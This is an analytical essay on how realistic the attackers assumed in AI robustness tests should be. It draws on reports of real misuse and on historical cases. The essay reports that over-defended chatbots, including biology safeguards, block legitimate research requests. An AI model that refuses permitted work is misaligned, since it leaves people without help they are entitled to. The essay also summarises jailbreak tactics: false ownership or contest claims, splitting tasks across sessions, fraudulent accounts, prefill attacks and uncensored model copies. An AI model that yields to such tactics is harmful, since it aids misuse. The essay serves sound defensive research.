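Critics of these tests point to three harms, and the evidence for them varies. One is that a company may pay for defences that no attacker will ever test. This could plausibly happen with network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that defending these detectors against gradient attacks is expensive and brings little benefit, because outsiders can't freely query the detectors or see their gradients. But it isn't clear that many companies have made this mistake. In a survey of 28 companies that Raff and colleagues cite, only six were ready to assign staff to building robust models. So far, researchers may account for most of the wasted effort.

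Over-defence can also make a product less useful. Strong privacy guarantees, for example, made image classifiers much less accurate. Over-defended chatbots can block legitimate requests that look dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), its evaluations could no longer rule out that its latest models would help with dangerous biological research. It therefore launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that restrict a wide range of biology questions, including some that vaccine researchers might ask. Anthropic doesn't say how much legitimate work these safeguards block, so we can't tell how much usefulness a tighter bound would have preserved.

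The best-documented harm is that real weaknesses go unmeasured. White-box tests of circuit breakers, for example, missed multi-turn attacks that worked against this defence. A test that gives every attacker full knowledge would also make a defence look worthless if it stops only attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues see a use for such defences, because attackers with limited knowledge are more common.

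### What attackers did in 2025 and 2026

Reports of real misuse mostly support the critics on gradients. *Keep going bro, you've got this*, by Cisco's security research group Talos, is based on prompt logs that attackers left on computers. Talos found no sophisticated encoding or other elaborate tricks. Attackers often just claimed to own the system they were targeting or to be taking part in a hacking contest. Some split a suspicious project into small tasks across several sessions. One person running a bulk-email operation overcame a model's objections by claiming, without proof, that the recipients were former users of his website.

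Google has described attackers using similar tactics, telling its Gemini model that they were security researchers or students in hacking contests. In May 2026, Google reported that a state-linked group had asked Gemini to act as a senior security auditor.

An American government test suggests why attackers need so little sophistication. In *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how its staff tried to get plans for physical attacks from Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. All four systems' safeguards reacted, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the staff got past them with common techniques and had a feasible plan from each system in less than 12 hours.

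None of the real attackers in these accounts seems to have needed gradients or a view of a model's activations. But some had other advantages that critics might call unrealistic. Anthropic describes an activist hacker who worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the credentials that let software use a model. It also says operators linked to Alibaba used more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the operators quickly switched to another. For attackers like these, a test that leaves out account bans is fairly realistic.

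Some real attackers also make large numbers of attempts. Anthropic reports that one AI company sent more than 12,000 requests, each using a different method to try to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Most methods failed, but the company then used the successful ones in a larger campaign. A Russian espionage group had AI agents repeatedly rebuild its malware until security products no longer detected it.

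Some attackers also benefit from changes that other people made to a model's weights. Talos saw one attacker give up on a model that refused and switch to an uncensored version, which did the task. People usually make uncensored versions by retraining or editing an open-weight model, so this attacker probably relied on someone else's white-box access. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that malware used by a Russia-linked group sent requests to open models hosted on the website Hugging Face.

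### Attacks that nobody noticed

All these reports cover only the attackers somebody caught. Talos depended on attackers making mistakes and leaving logs. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned, choosing those with enough detail. They examined what people used Claude for, not how those people got past its safeguards. Anthropic's later report covers cases chosen for being notable and novel, so it can't show how common each tactic is either.

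The lack of reported gradient attacks is good evidence that they are rare only if someone would have noticed them. An attacker can compute a prompt privately on an open model, but must eventually send it to the closed model they want to attack. Gradient searches often produce apparent gibberish, so developers would probably have noticed if many people were using them. But someone can retrain an open-weight model at home without sending its developer anything. The lack of reports is therefore some evidence about attacks on closed models and very little about attacks on open ones. Apruzzese and colleagues answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

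Attackers may also be using simple tactics only because those still work. With one exception, the misuse in Anthropic's report didn't involve its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, which have stronger safeguards. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used Claude's weakest models because classifiers blocked the work on better ones. Another group used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. These people got around better safeguards by switching models, so they didn't need a new method of attack. If every capable model had good safeguards, some of them might turn to more sophisticated attacks. Raff and colleagues expect attackers to do this to companies that improve only their ordinary security, because attacking the model will eventually take the least effort.

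### Affordances that became real

Defenders of strong tests reply that an attacker capability that is unrealistic now may become realistic later. Their best historical example is the chosen-ciphertext attack in cryptography, in which the attacker submits encrypted messages they designed and learns something about how they decrypt. Many engineers considered this a theoretical concern, reasoning that no sensible server would decrypt messages for strangers.

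In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher, a cryptographer at Bell Labs, showed that web servers gave strangers a small amount of this help, because their error messages revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format. By sending about a million carefully chosen messages, an attacker could work out the secret that protected someone else's recorded session. In 2017, Hanno Böck and colleagues found variants of the flaw on more than a quarter of the 100 most popular web domains, including Facebook's.

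Language models have gone through similar changes much faster, but other affordances have remained theoretical:

| Affordance | What happened |
|---|---|
| A copy of a restricted model's weights | In March 2023, someone leaked the weights of Meta's LLaMA about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers |
| Gradients for attacking a closed model | In July 2023, researchers published prompts computed on open models that also worked on closed ones |
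| Retraining a closed model | In August 2023, OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Writing the start of the model's reply | Anthropic let customers do this, and by April 2024 researchers had used it to jailbreak Claude models |
| Seeing data encrypted under several related keys | In 2009, researchers used this to attack the AES-256 cipher in theory; no practical attack is known |
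| Changing an image imperceptibly | Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case in 2018 where an attacker would need to |
| Gradients of a network intrusion detector | No known real intruder had used them by 2026 |

We can't tell from this list how often unrealistic affordances become real, because people remember the surprises and forget the many assumptions that never mattered. An affordance in the last three rows could also become real later. Most of the attacks in the other rows came from researchers, so they show that criminals could have used these affordances, not that they did.

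The two groups seem to differ in ways that could help testers. Affordances became real when companies had commercial reasons to offer them, when something leaked, or when attackers could study a similar system. They remained theoretical when attackers had an easier alternative, such as knocking over a stop sign, or when designers could easily avoid the problem. For example, well-designed products choose AES keys independently at random, so attackers have no related keys to exploit. By this reasoning, a customer's ability to retrain a closed model was always a better candidate for testing than an imperceptible change to a road sign.

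### Deciding how far ahead to prepare

The longer a system stays in use, the more time its attackers have to gain new affordances. If an affordance has a 5% chance of becoming available each year, the chance that it becomes available is about 2.5% within six months and about 40% within ten years. Testing against a strong attacker is therefore more relevant for a model that people will use for a decade than for one that its developer will replace in six months.

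Developers can wait for some attacks to appear before defending against them, if they can respond quickly. Attackers used to edit the part of the conversation before Claude's hidden reasoning to make the model reveal that reasoning. With Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic stopped new API accounts from making such edits. Meta had no equivalent option after LLaMA leaked, because it couldn't remove the copies from other people's computers. But even a closed model's developer can't undo the harm that attackers do before it responds.

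Severity matters most when a single successful attack would be disastrous. A spam filter that misses a thousand messages is annoying, but its owner can learn from the failures. A developer can't rely on learning from failures when a model might help someone start a pandemic. In the formula for robust classifiers, c would be enormous, so even a small p could justify a large loss of usefulness. But nobody knows p for an attack that has never happened, and a high enough c would justify almost any defence. So developers still need to ask whether an easier attack would get the same result, and whether the defence would stop it.

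For a network intrusion detector that its owner retrains every few months, the critics are probably right that testers should try realistic tactics first. Testers can also check whether gradients add much by running the same search with random changes, as *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) does for a malware detector. A closed chatbot needs tests of false claims, long conversations and replacement accounts, because attackers already use them. GAO's results suggest that these tests can be quick, leaving budget for stronger attacks on the most dangerous capabilities.

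The critics' argument is weakest for a highly capable open-weight model, because its users have the weights and gradients from the day of release. Tests that give attackers the same access would be worthwhile even if no one had yet reported a criminal using it.
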